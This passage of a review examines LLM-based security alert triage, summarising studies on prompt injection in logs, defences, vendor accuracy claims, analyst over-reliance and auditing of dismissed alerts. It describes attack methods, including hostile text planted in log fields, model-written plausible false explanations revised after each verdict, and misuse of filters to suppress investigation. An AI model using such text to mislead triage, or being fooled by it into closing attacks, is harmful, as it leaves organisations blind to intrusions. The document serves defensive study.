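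Misleading summaries are also hard to detect. With no defence, the most effective text made 96% of summaries misleading. A check for explicit benign labels would have missed nearly all of these summaries. Most left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Ordinary summarising errors can't explain these results, because another kind of text produced no misleading summaries.

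The averages understate the risk from an attacker who knows which text works. They include two kinds of text that almost never worked, and even the lowest average, 11.8%, includes a 38% failure rate for one kind of text in summaries.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) found the opposite pattern in newer models. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3 32B on 64 contaminated cases per task. On average, the models gave the wrong severity label in 43% of cases but failed to produce an adequate summary in only 13%.

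The scoring may account for much of the difference. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares required the exact severity level, but accepted a summary that covered half of the key points. Pandey and Bhujang counted a classification as misled only if it labelled an attack as benign, but were stricter about summaries. Some of the wrong severity labels also had nothing to do with the hostile text. The model got the label right on clean evidence and wrong on the contaminated version in only about 23% of paired cases.

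Neither study establishes which step is weaker, so a team needs to test both steps with its own model. It should also test them together, because an attacker needs to succeed against only one.

Overall success rates vary just as much, so no single study's rate is a safe estimate for another system. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026, USENIX Security) found that hostile text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three undefended commercial models. *The blind sentinel* (Emerging Evaluations Project) reports a rate of 16.1% over 2,250 runs of a log summariser with five open models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that agents that fix faults in cloud systems carried out planted commands between 0% and 86.2% of the time, depending on the model.

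### Plausible explanations

Canale tested hostile text in the simulated company. Fixed text written as instructions rarely worked. When he put it in every field the attackers could write to, it made flash-lite close one attack that it would otherwise have kept, but also made it keep three that it would otherwise have closed. The text did not make Gemini 4 close any attacks.

Plausible harmless explanations worked much better. In this test, another model wrote them and could revise them after seeing each verdict, up to eight times against flash-lite and four times against Gemini 4.

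| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without any added text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Other attacks closed on the first attempt | 6 of 27 (22%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Other attacks closed within all attempts | 15 of 27 (56%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| The same, with a closing policy | 8 of 27 (30%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |

The first-attempt figures are probably closer to what a SOC would face, since an outsider seldom sees the SOC's verdicts. Attackers also risk detection when they try, because more than 80% of the attempts against each model ended with a malicious verdict. A SOC that watches for repeated attempts could use them as a warning.

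The evidence on Gemini 4 is weak because some of its four closures may be due to chance. In the earlier test with fixed text, about 10% of verdicts changed for unrelated reasons. Ordinary mistakes were still the bigger problem for flash-lite, which closed more attacks without any added text than the explanations caused it to close.

Switching to another model might not help much. Canale reused the explanations against a small model trained for triage. That model closed 5 of 34 attacks without the explanations, and 11 when the attacker could pick the best explanation for each attack.

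False explanations in logs are hard to defend against because they look like honest ones. A model has to accept some explanations that activity is harmless, or it could never recognise a benign trigger. Canale's prompt already told the model to treat every field as untrusted data, but the model still has to judge whether an explanation in that data is true, and the record alone may not show that.

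Bayes' rule shows why the source of evidence matters. In the invented SOC, an entry in the register of approved scanners was strong evidence that an alert was harmless, because such entries were 100 times as common in harmless cases as in attacks. Suppose a scanner identifies itself in a field that anyone can write to, and attackers copy that text as often as approved scanners use it. The text is equally common in attacks and harmless cases, so it does not change the probability of an attack.

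### Marking, filtering and fixed outputs

Marking fields as data means putting each one inside labels and telling the model that the contents are not instructions. Pandey and Bhujang found that this cut misled classifications from 21% to 8%, but misled summaries only from 38% to 31%. It takes little effort and is worth doing, but it gives the least protection to summarising, the step the running example depends on most.

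Filters try to remove or block hostile text before the model reads it. Gazani and colleagues tested two filters on 20 alerts containing such text. Fixed rules stopped 3, and a check by a language model stopped 18. The model check is clearly better, but with only 20 alerts, its true miss rate could be from about 1% to 32%. Both filters examined each alert separately. Karanjai and colleagues found that hostile text spread over several log entries still succeeded 76.4% of the time, so a filter also needs to check the combined evidence.

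Filtering can also remove evidence. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares used filtering alone, all four models did worse at triage, and the average failure rate rose from 43% to 58%. In another task, the models had to list indicators of compromise, such as an attacker's web addresses. A general filter left them with 51% to 75% of the indicators, while a version designed to preserve indicators left them with at least 94%.

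A safer filter would keep the original record for analysts and escalate when it finds hostile text. Gazani and colleagues do something similar by raising a new high-severity alert whenever their model check blocks something. Without these safeguards, an attacker could use the filter to stop an alert from being investigated. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists this denial of analysis among the harms, along with suppressed detections and decoy investigations.

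A fixed output form limits the model to a few labels or prewritten sentences. The model then cannot pass hostile text to the next step, but it can still choose the wrong label. Marking alone failed 15% of the time against the hostile text that worked best on undefended classification, while marking with fixed output failed 33% of the time.

Karanjai and colleagues combined input filters, a more defensive prompt and output checks, which cut successful attacks by 90.4% but left a failure rate of 8.4%. If every attack on the invented SOC contained text written to mislead the model, and the system made no other mistakes, its recall would be about 0.916, barely above the break-even point of 0.905. With the 11.8% average failure rate from Pandey and Bhujang, recall would be 0.882, and automatic closing would cost more than having people read every alert.

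### Checks outside the model

In tests by Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, fixed rules for severity helped more than filtering. Their code looks for certain evidence, such as misuse of a privileged account, and sets the severity regardless of the model's output.

| Defence | Wrong severity labels, average of four models |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Filtering alone | 58% |
| Severity rules alone | 13% |
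| Both | 9% |

The researchers wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of attack in their tests, so the rules would probably help less with unfamiliar attacks. One rule can also lower severity from critical to high. In a system that closes alerts automatically, it would be safer if such rules could only raise severity.

Code can also check that the events a model cites exist. This catches invented evidence, but not misreadings of real evidence. When two trained models in Canale's tests examined real attacks, about 99% of the events they cited belonged to the attack, yet they closed 16% and 27% of the attack alerts. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring specific evidence for any benign judgement. Code could apply a stricter rule and accept a benign verdict only if it cites at least one record that an outsider could not have written.

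In Canale's test, a closing policy, which limits in code what the model may close, roughly halved the success of the explanations. The policy sets conditions on a risk score and a confidence score. An explanation that persuades the model doesn't lower the risk score, because that comes from the detectors, but it may raise the confidence score, which comes from the model itself.

The full pipeline lost none of the seven attacks that the explanations targeted. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but each attack had another alert that the attacker could not influence. With only seven attacks, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 35%.

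The best protection against a false explanation is to check it against an independent source. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares block high-risk actions unless the model cites at least two different sources, but an outsider may be able to create both by making two requests, so counting sources is not enough. If a log entry contains a claim that a program is part of approved maintenance, the code should look for that approval in the company's change records and send the alert to an analyst if it finds none.

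### Why another round may not help

A second round of investigation can't help if the hostile text has already produced a confident benign verdict, because that verdict ends the loop. If the verdict step requests more data, the text is still in the logs, and any search that matches the same record returns it again. The new summary may then contain the same error.

The first round can also affect the second, because the investigation step plans its new searches from the previous verdict. If hostile text in the logs has made the summary focus on a supposed maintenance job, the agent may search for more signs of maintenance and overlook the attack. AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues designed, has a related weakness, because its ledger carries any hostile text forward with the rest of the evidence.

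Agreement between rounds is therefore weak evidence, like several empty results from nearly identical searches. Pandey and Bhujang, Gazani and colleagues, and Dai and Guerra-Manzanares all tested cases in a single pass, so their results do not measure how often a second round would correct the error or repeat it.

A useful second round would search different records from the first. For a supposed maintenance job, the agent could check the change records, query the login system for the account that started the job, and look up the machine in the company's register. It should also write its second summary without seeing the first, and ordinary code should select at least some of the searches, so that text in the original record cannot determine where the agent searches next.

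## Reports from working security teams

Unlike researchers who build a simulation, a working SOC does not know which alerts come from attacks, so it usually reports something easier to measure, such as how fast analysts close cases or how often they agree with the model. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 119 sources on alert screening and found that methods had advanced faster than testing in real operations. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, nonetheless describes AI as fast becoming a mainstay of SOCs, although trust is still lacking.

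### Elastic's 92%

In August 2026, Elastic reported that the AI verdicts in its own security operations centre were correct 92% of the time, up from 60%, without a change of model. The company credits the rule instructions, past cases and user details, such as whether someone joined recently or is about to leave, that it now fetches before its agents start work. Elastic sells the software that runs the pipeline.

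"Correct" means the AI's verdict matched the reason an analyst chose when closing the case. Elastic doesn't say how many cases there were or how many were real attacks. If attacks were rare, a system could miss all of them and still be right 92% of the time.

In the article's example, a rule fired 50 times and 48 of the alerts were false positives, so a program that always answered "false positive" would be right 96% of the time. If most of Elastic's rules are like this, a system that was right only 60% of the time must have called many harmless alerts suspicious. In the one correction that the article shows, an agent also identified its own earlier ratings as too severe. Most of the improvement may therefore be a fall in false alarms, which helps analysts but does not indicate what share of real attacks the system catches.

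The analysts' labels probably also became less independent of the AI. When the score was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI summaries, so their closing reasons were largely their own. After the changes, they began checking the summary and closing the case straight away. The SOC then added a button to its chat channel, "Close Case: AI Correct", which assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. Some of the rise in the score could come from analysts agreeing with the AI more readily.

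Elastic closes obvious false positives with fixed queries before any model call. This uses no tokens, but the closures have no label to be compared with unless an analyst also looks at those alerts.

*Articles by Maggie Musquez* reports that Elastic later decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own, after measuring the AI's accuracy at each confidence level. This is a sensible way to choose a cut-off if the labels are accurate. If the labels are again the analysts' closing reasons, any attack that both the AI and the analyst missed counts as a correct closure. The cut-off must also be very strict, because even 99% accuracy would fall far short of what the invented SOC needs.

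### How a wrong closure becomes a precedent

Elastic's agents learn from closed cases. A lookup collects the cases from the same rule over the past 30 days, and an agent called the Pattern Finder compares them with the new alert. According to its prompt, the analyst's closing reason and written summary "should be seen as the truth".

A single mistake could spread through this loop as follows:

1. An intruder logs in with a stolen password, and a rule for unusual logins raises an alert. The AI calls it benign because the user often travels.
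2. A busy analyst reads the summary and presses the button. The case now has closure notes and a human's name on it.
3. The intruder logs in again the next day. The Pattern Finder reads the closed case as a confirmed harmless login and, following its instructions, links to it because the activity is the same.
4. The investigating agent receives this history and returns a benign verdict with more confidence. The analyst sees a precedent and closes the second case faster than the first.

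The dashboard counts both closures as correct. An isolated mistake should expire after 30 days, which is an advantage over rule exclusions, since most of those stay in force for years. But each new closure restarts the 30 days, so if an intruder is active every week, each closed alert becomes a precedent for closing the next one.

The feedback loop corrects mistakes that analysts notice, because the agents can read why an analyst overruled an earlier verdict. But analysts notice false alarms far more often than wrong benign verdicts. Somebody investigates a false alarm, finds a harmless cause and records it, whereas no correction follows when an analyst accepts a wrong benign verdict. Over time this feedback should push the agents towards closing more alerts, whether or not that is safe.

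An alert can also be too risky to dismiss even if most past alerts from the same rule were harmless. In the article's example, 48 of 50 alerts were false positives. If the other two were real attacks, the rule's attack rate was 4%, which is 400 times the dismissal threshold at the invented SOC. An agent would then be wrong to close the next alert just because most of the earlier ones were false positives.

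A safer design would record how each case was closed and give one-click closures little or no weight. It would count repeated alerts about the same user and machine as one precedent. It would also require some evidence about the new alert itself, such as a travel booking that matches the login, before closing it.

### Faster detection and response

Some operators report speed instead of accuracy. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a system in the 5G core network of a large telecom operator. The system cut the average times to detect and respond to attacks by 40% and human work by a factor of 12. Elastic reports that an investigation that took a person 30 minutes now takes under 3.

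These are large savings, and speed matters when an intruder is already inside. But an average detection time covers only the attacks that the SOC detects. Suppose a SOC detects four attacks after 1, 2, 3 and 10 hours, an average of 4 hours. If a new triage system wrongly closes the alerts about the 10-hour attack, the SOC misses that attack and its average falls to 2 hours, which it would report as a 50% improvement.

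The gain in the telecom figures may not come mainly from triage either. InfoQ's article argues that the bottleneck in a mature SOC is usually keeping the detection rules up to date, so better rules could account for part of the gain.

### A companion in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how analysts use such a system. For the study, two doctoral students worked as tier-1 analysts in the SOC of a large American university for about 14 months. They built an agent, the Companion, that gathers evidence for an alert and drafts the closing report. It runs mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, on a computer inside the SOC. Its tools can only read data, and it cannot close a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert).

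During the last four months, other analysts could use the Companion on real alerts if they wished. The SOC's managers limited it to experienced staff, who were more likely to notice errors. The researchers then compared its drafts with the reports that analysts filed for 108 tickets. Six analysts contributed, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

The analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%. This table shows what happened to the verdicts. A few of its counts are calculated from the paper's totals.

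| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made the verdict less serious on 34 tickets and more serious on only 2. Local knowledge explains many of the changes. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign came from one rule, which matches connections through the Cloudflare Tunnel service. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but none of the Companion's tools could have provided this information. The analysts are probably right about most of these alerts, though an intruder could use the same kind of tunnel and have the alert closed for the same reason.

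The first row, where the analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts, matters most for automatic closing. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so it is unclear whether the Companion was right every time or the analysts missed its mistakes. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy, since they had read the Companion's reasoning before deciding.

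On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty. That is reasonable when the analyst knows the answer. But if a system like Elastic's later used those reports as precedents, it would be drawing on firm conclusions with no record that the Companion had been uncertain.

### Evidence that analysts can check

Whether analysts used the Companion depended heavily on how it presented evidence. At first it reported search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. Banstola and colleagues then made the software take a screenshot of each source page and attach it to the draft. In the last four weeks, analysts used the Companion on 48% of the SOC's tickets. The researchers also changed other things during this period, including the report's default layout, so the screenshots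 may not explain the whole increase.

Screenshots protect well against invented evidence because the tool produces them, whereas the model writes the text. In one case, the Companion named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Like citations, however, screenshots cannot show evidence that the agent missed.

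On 12 tickets, the Companion's tools found no information about the device, user or content involved, and the analyst supplied it by hand. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 usually closed the alert when such information was missing.

Banstola and colleagues consider their observations somewhat reassuring about over-reliance (accepting the AI's output without enough checking). Analysts distrusted the reports until they could check them, changed verdicts they disagreed with and caught several errors, but the number of errors they missed cannot be inferred from those they caught. On 91 of the 108 tickets, nobody messaged the Companion again after the opening request. Near the end of the study, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The tool was unofficial and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers suggest that trust might change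 if management formally approved it.

The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them between 30% and 50% of their time. The measured times support this for two of them. One of those two closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 minutes by hand. The third user took a median of 20.6 minutes, longer than their own estimate of 8 minutes for a routine ticket but within their estimate for a complex one. The analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, so these figures don't apply to the whole queue.

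### When the verdict is wrong on purpose

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure over-reliance. Bono (2025) did this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a study at Microsoft, which sells the agent tested. The agent handles phishing emails, which use deception to try to steal passwords or install malware. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts sorted real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious.

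The agent had judged all 93 original emails correctly, so Bono created errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. Each analyst received 25 emails, including one malicious email and one harmless email whose verdicts had been reversed. One group of 52 analysts worked without AI, and another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The table shows how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's verdicts, which the first group never saw.

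| Email and agent's verdict | Without AI | With AI verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly called malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, wrongly called harmless | 17% | 46% |

Nearly half of the analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict accepted it, while 17% of those working unaided made the same mistake. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, so over-reliance in this trial increased missed attacks without a matching rise in false alarms.

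The trial also gives a rough idea of how misleading Elastic's measure could be. Across all 25 emails, analysts who didn't see the agent's verdicts agreed with them about 65% of the time, compared with about 83% for those who did. Most of the extra agreement was correct, because the agent was usually right. But a dashboard that compared its verdicts with the analysts' answers would have shown the agent improving by 18 percentage points, even though its verdicts were the same for both groups.

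Some of the analysts' trust was a sensible response to the rules of the trial. They were competing for pay that depended partly on speed, and they had been told in the instructions, accurately, that 95% of "harmless" verdicts were right. A correct answer earned four points for a malicious email and one for a harmless email. Calling an email malicious therefore earned more points on average only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded one in five, so it made sense for an analyst who saw nothing suspicious to accept a "harmless" verdict. In a SOC where a missed attack costs as much as 10,000 reviews, analysts who did the same would be far too trusting.

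### Whether people should review benign verdicts

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono argues that the trial supports this design, because if analysts mostly agree with the agent's benign verdicts, reviewing those emails takes time and catches little.

With this design, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without AI. About 83% of the gain came from not reviewing emails the agent had labelled harmless. When Bono assumed that the agent was less accurate and that there were more malicious emails, the ratio was still 3.1 to 1.

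The evidence on safety is weaker. On the original emails, recall was 88% with the agent and 79% without it, but the agent had made no errors on those emails, and only 11 of them were malicious. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, the agent's recall was close to 80%. At that level, recall with the agent was 70%, 9 points below that of the analysts working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gains do not come with weaker protection. However, an agent with 80% recall does appear to weaken protection. If it passes 80% of malicious emails to analysts and they confirm 88% of those, the SOC catches about 70%, compared with 79% without the agent.

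The results also support a different design, in which a reviewer takes a second look at benign verdicts without knowing what the agent decided. The analysts who never saw the verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly called harmless. They also wrongly called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, so reviewing every email this way would produce many false alarms. The number would be manageable for a sample of emails.

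### Who keeps the decision

Practitioners know that over-reliance is a risk. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Each participant sketched an ideal workflow, argued against it, and rated five risks supplied by the researchers, such as invented information and data leaks. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

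Most participants blamed people and working conditions more than the models. Junior analysts may lack the knowledge to question a fluent answer, and tired or hurried ones may accept it to save time. Sharing the decision with a machine can also make an analyst feel less responsible for it. One manager said that when the model works well, somebody skips a review because that is easier, and eventually the model is making decisions nobody chose to give it. A few participants admitted they did not always check the output.

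The people interviewed had volunteered to give their opinions on language models, and the researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list. Still, the opinions fit the results of Microsoft's trial. Newer models may fix some of the technical problems raised in the interviews, but better models could make over-reliance worse, since people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right.

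Most participants wanted a person to make the final decision, and a majority thought that models should lean towards false alarms. That would protect against missed attacks at first, but it would also add to the queue that causes alert fatigue, one of the conditions that participants said led to over-reliance.

The security chiefs supported automation more strongly, saying they had no choice given the volume of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to triage alerts about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. Analysts put more emphasis on checking by hand. This fits a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts in one SOC. According to Thurner and colleagues, the study found that analysts mostly used models to make sense of data, and much less for high-stakes decisions.

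Security teams that formally keep a person in charge differ in how much that person decides. In the university SOC, analysts gathered missing facts and rejected a third of the verdicts. At Elastic, an analyst can close a case by pressing a button under a summary that the model is prompted to write with "no hedging" for a reader who has five seconds. The Elastic analyst has much less chance to notice a mistake than the university analysts do.

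The practitioners had often not implemented the safeguards they proposed. Nearly all mentioned connecting the model to their organisation's own documents and records, but only one had done it. Many wanted explanations and sources for each verdict, but one engineer warned that a model can give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. In Microsoft's trial, nearly half the analysts accepted wrong benign verdicts that came with plausible explanations.

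Another proposal is to show analysts a calibrated confidence together with how serious a mistake would be. Chowdhury and Tanvir's January 2026 study found that this led to far fewer missed attacks, but it used fixed cut-offs in code in place of analysts' decisions. The result therefore shows what would happen if people followed the display exactly. Tired analysts might ignore it or trust it too much. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign analysts to different displays and plant wrong verdicts, as Bono did.

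### Auditing dismissed alerts

A SOC can learn its miss rate only by rechecking some of the alerts it dismissed. Agreement, closing times and analysts' impressions can't reveal it, because a missed attack looks the same as a correct dismissal in all of them.

Suppose the invented SOC uses the system with a recall of 0.5. The system dismisses about 9,495 of the 10,000 alerts, including five attacks. The SOC pays analysts $20 per alert to review a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

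| Alerts rechecked | Cost | Chance that the sample includes a missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $6,000 | 15% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 43% |
| 4,300 | $86,000 | 95% |

An audit of 300 alerts would find no missed attacks at least 85% of the time, even though the system misses half of all attacks. When a random sample of *n* alerts contains no attacks, the true attack rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 alerts, that is 1%, or about 95 missed attacks among the 9,495. A clean result from a small audit is therefore very weak evidence of safety, although results from repeated audits can be combined as long as the system and the attacks stay much the same.

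Reviewers also miss attacks. If they recognise 83% of the attacks the AI missed, as the analysts without AI did in Bono's trial, 300 reviews would find about as many as 250 perfect ones. The audit should hide the AI's verdicts and mix dismissed alerts with escalated ones, so that reviewers don't know the AI judged the whole batch harmless. Somebody also needs to confirm each apparent attack, for instance by asking the machine's owner, before the SOC counts it as a miss.

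The audit can find more missed attacks for the same money if it concentrates on risky dismissals. These might include dismissals of alerts about important servers, dismissals based mainly on precedent, and dismissals where no search returned a record. In the records of Tsegai and colleagues, attacks made up 18% of the dismissals where no search returned a record and about 9% of the others.

Suppose 500 of the 9,495 dismissals fall into such a group and contain three of the five missed attacks. Reviewing all 500 costs $10,000, and reviewers who recognise 83% of attacks would find two or three of them. The SOC should still check a random sample of 300 from the other 8,995, because its idea of what is risky may be wrong. Each alert in that sample represents about 30 others, so the estimated number of missed attacks is

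attacks found among the 500 + 30 × attacks found among the 300.

If the reviewers find two attacks in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is two. The true number could be much higher because the second sample is small, but the SOC can study the two failures and correct the closure notes before they affect other cases.

Staging attacks is a way to measure recall with less work. A team can carry out harmless versions of real attacks on its own network and count how many the triage system escalates. If the system escalates all of 31 independent attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that its recall for attacks of that kind is above 0.905, the break-even point. The test doesn't cover methods the team didn't think to stage, so the SOC should also trace every real intrusion it discovers by other means, such as a customer complaint, and check whether the system had closed any alerts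 about it.
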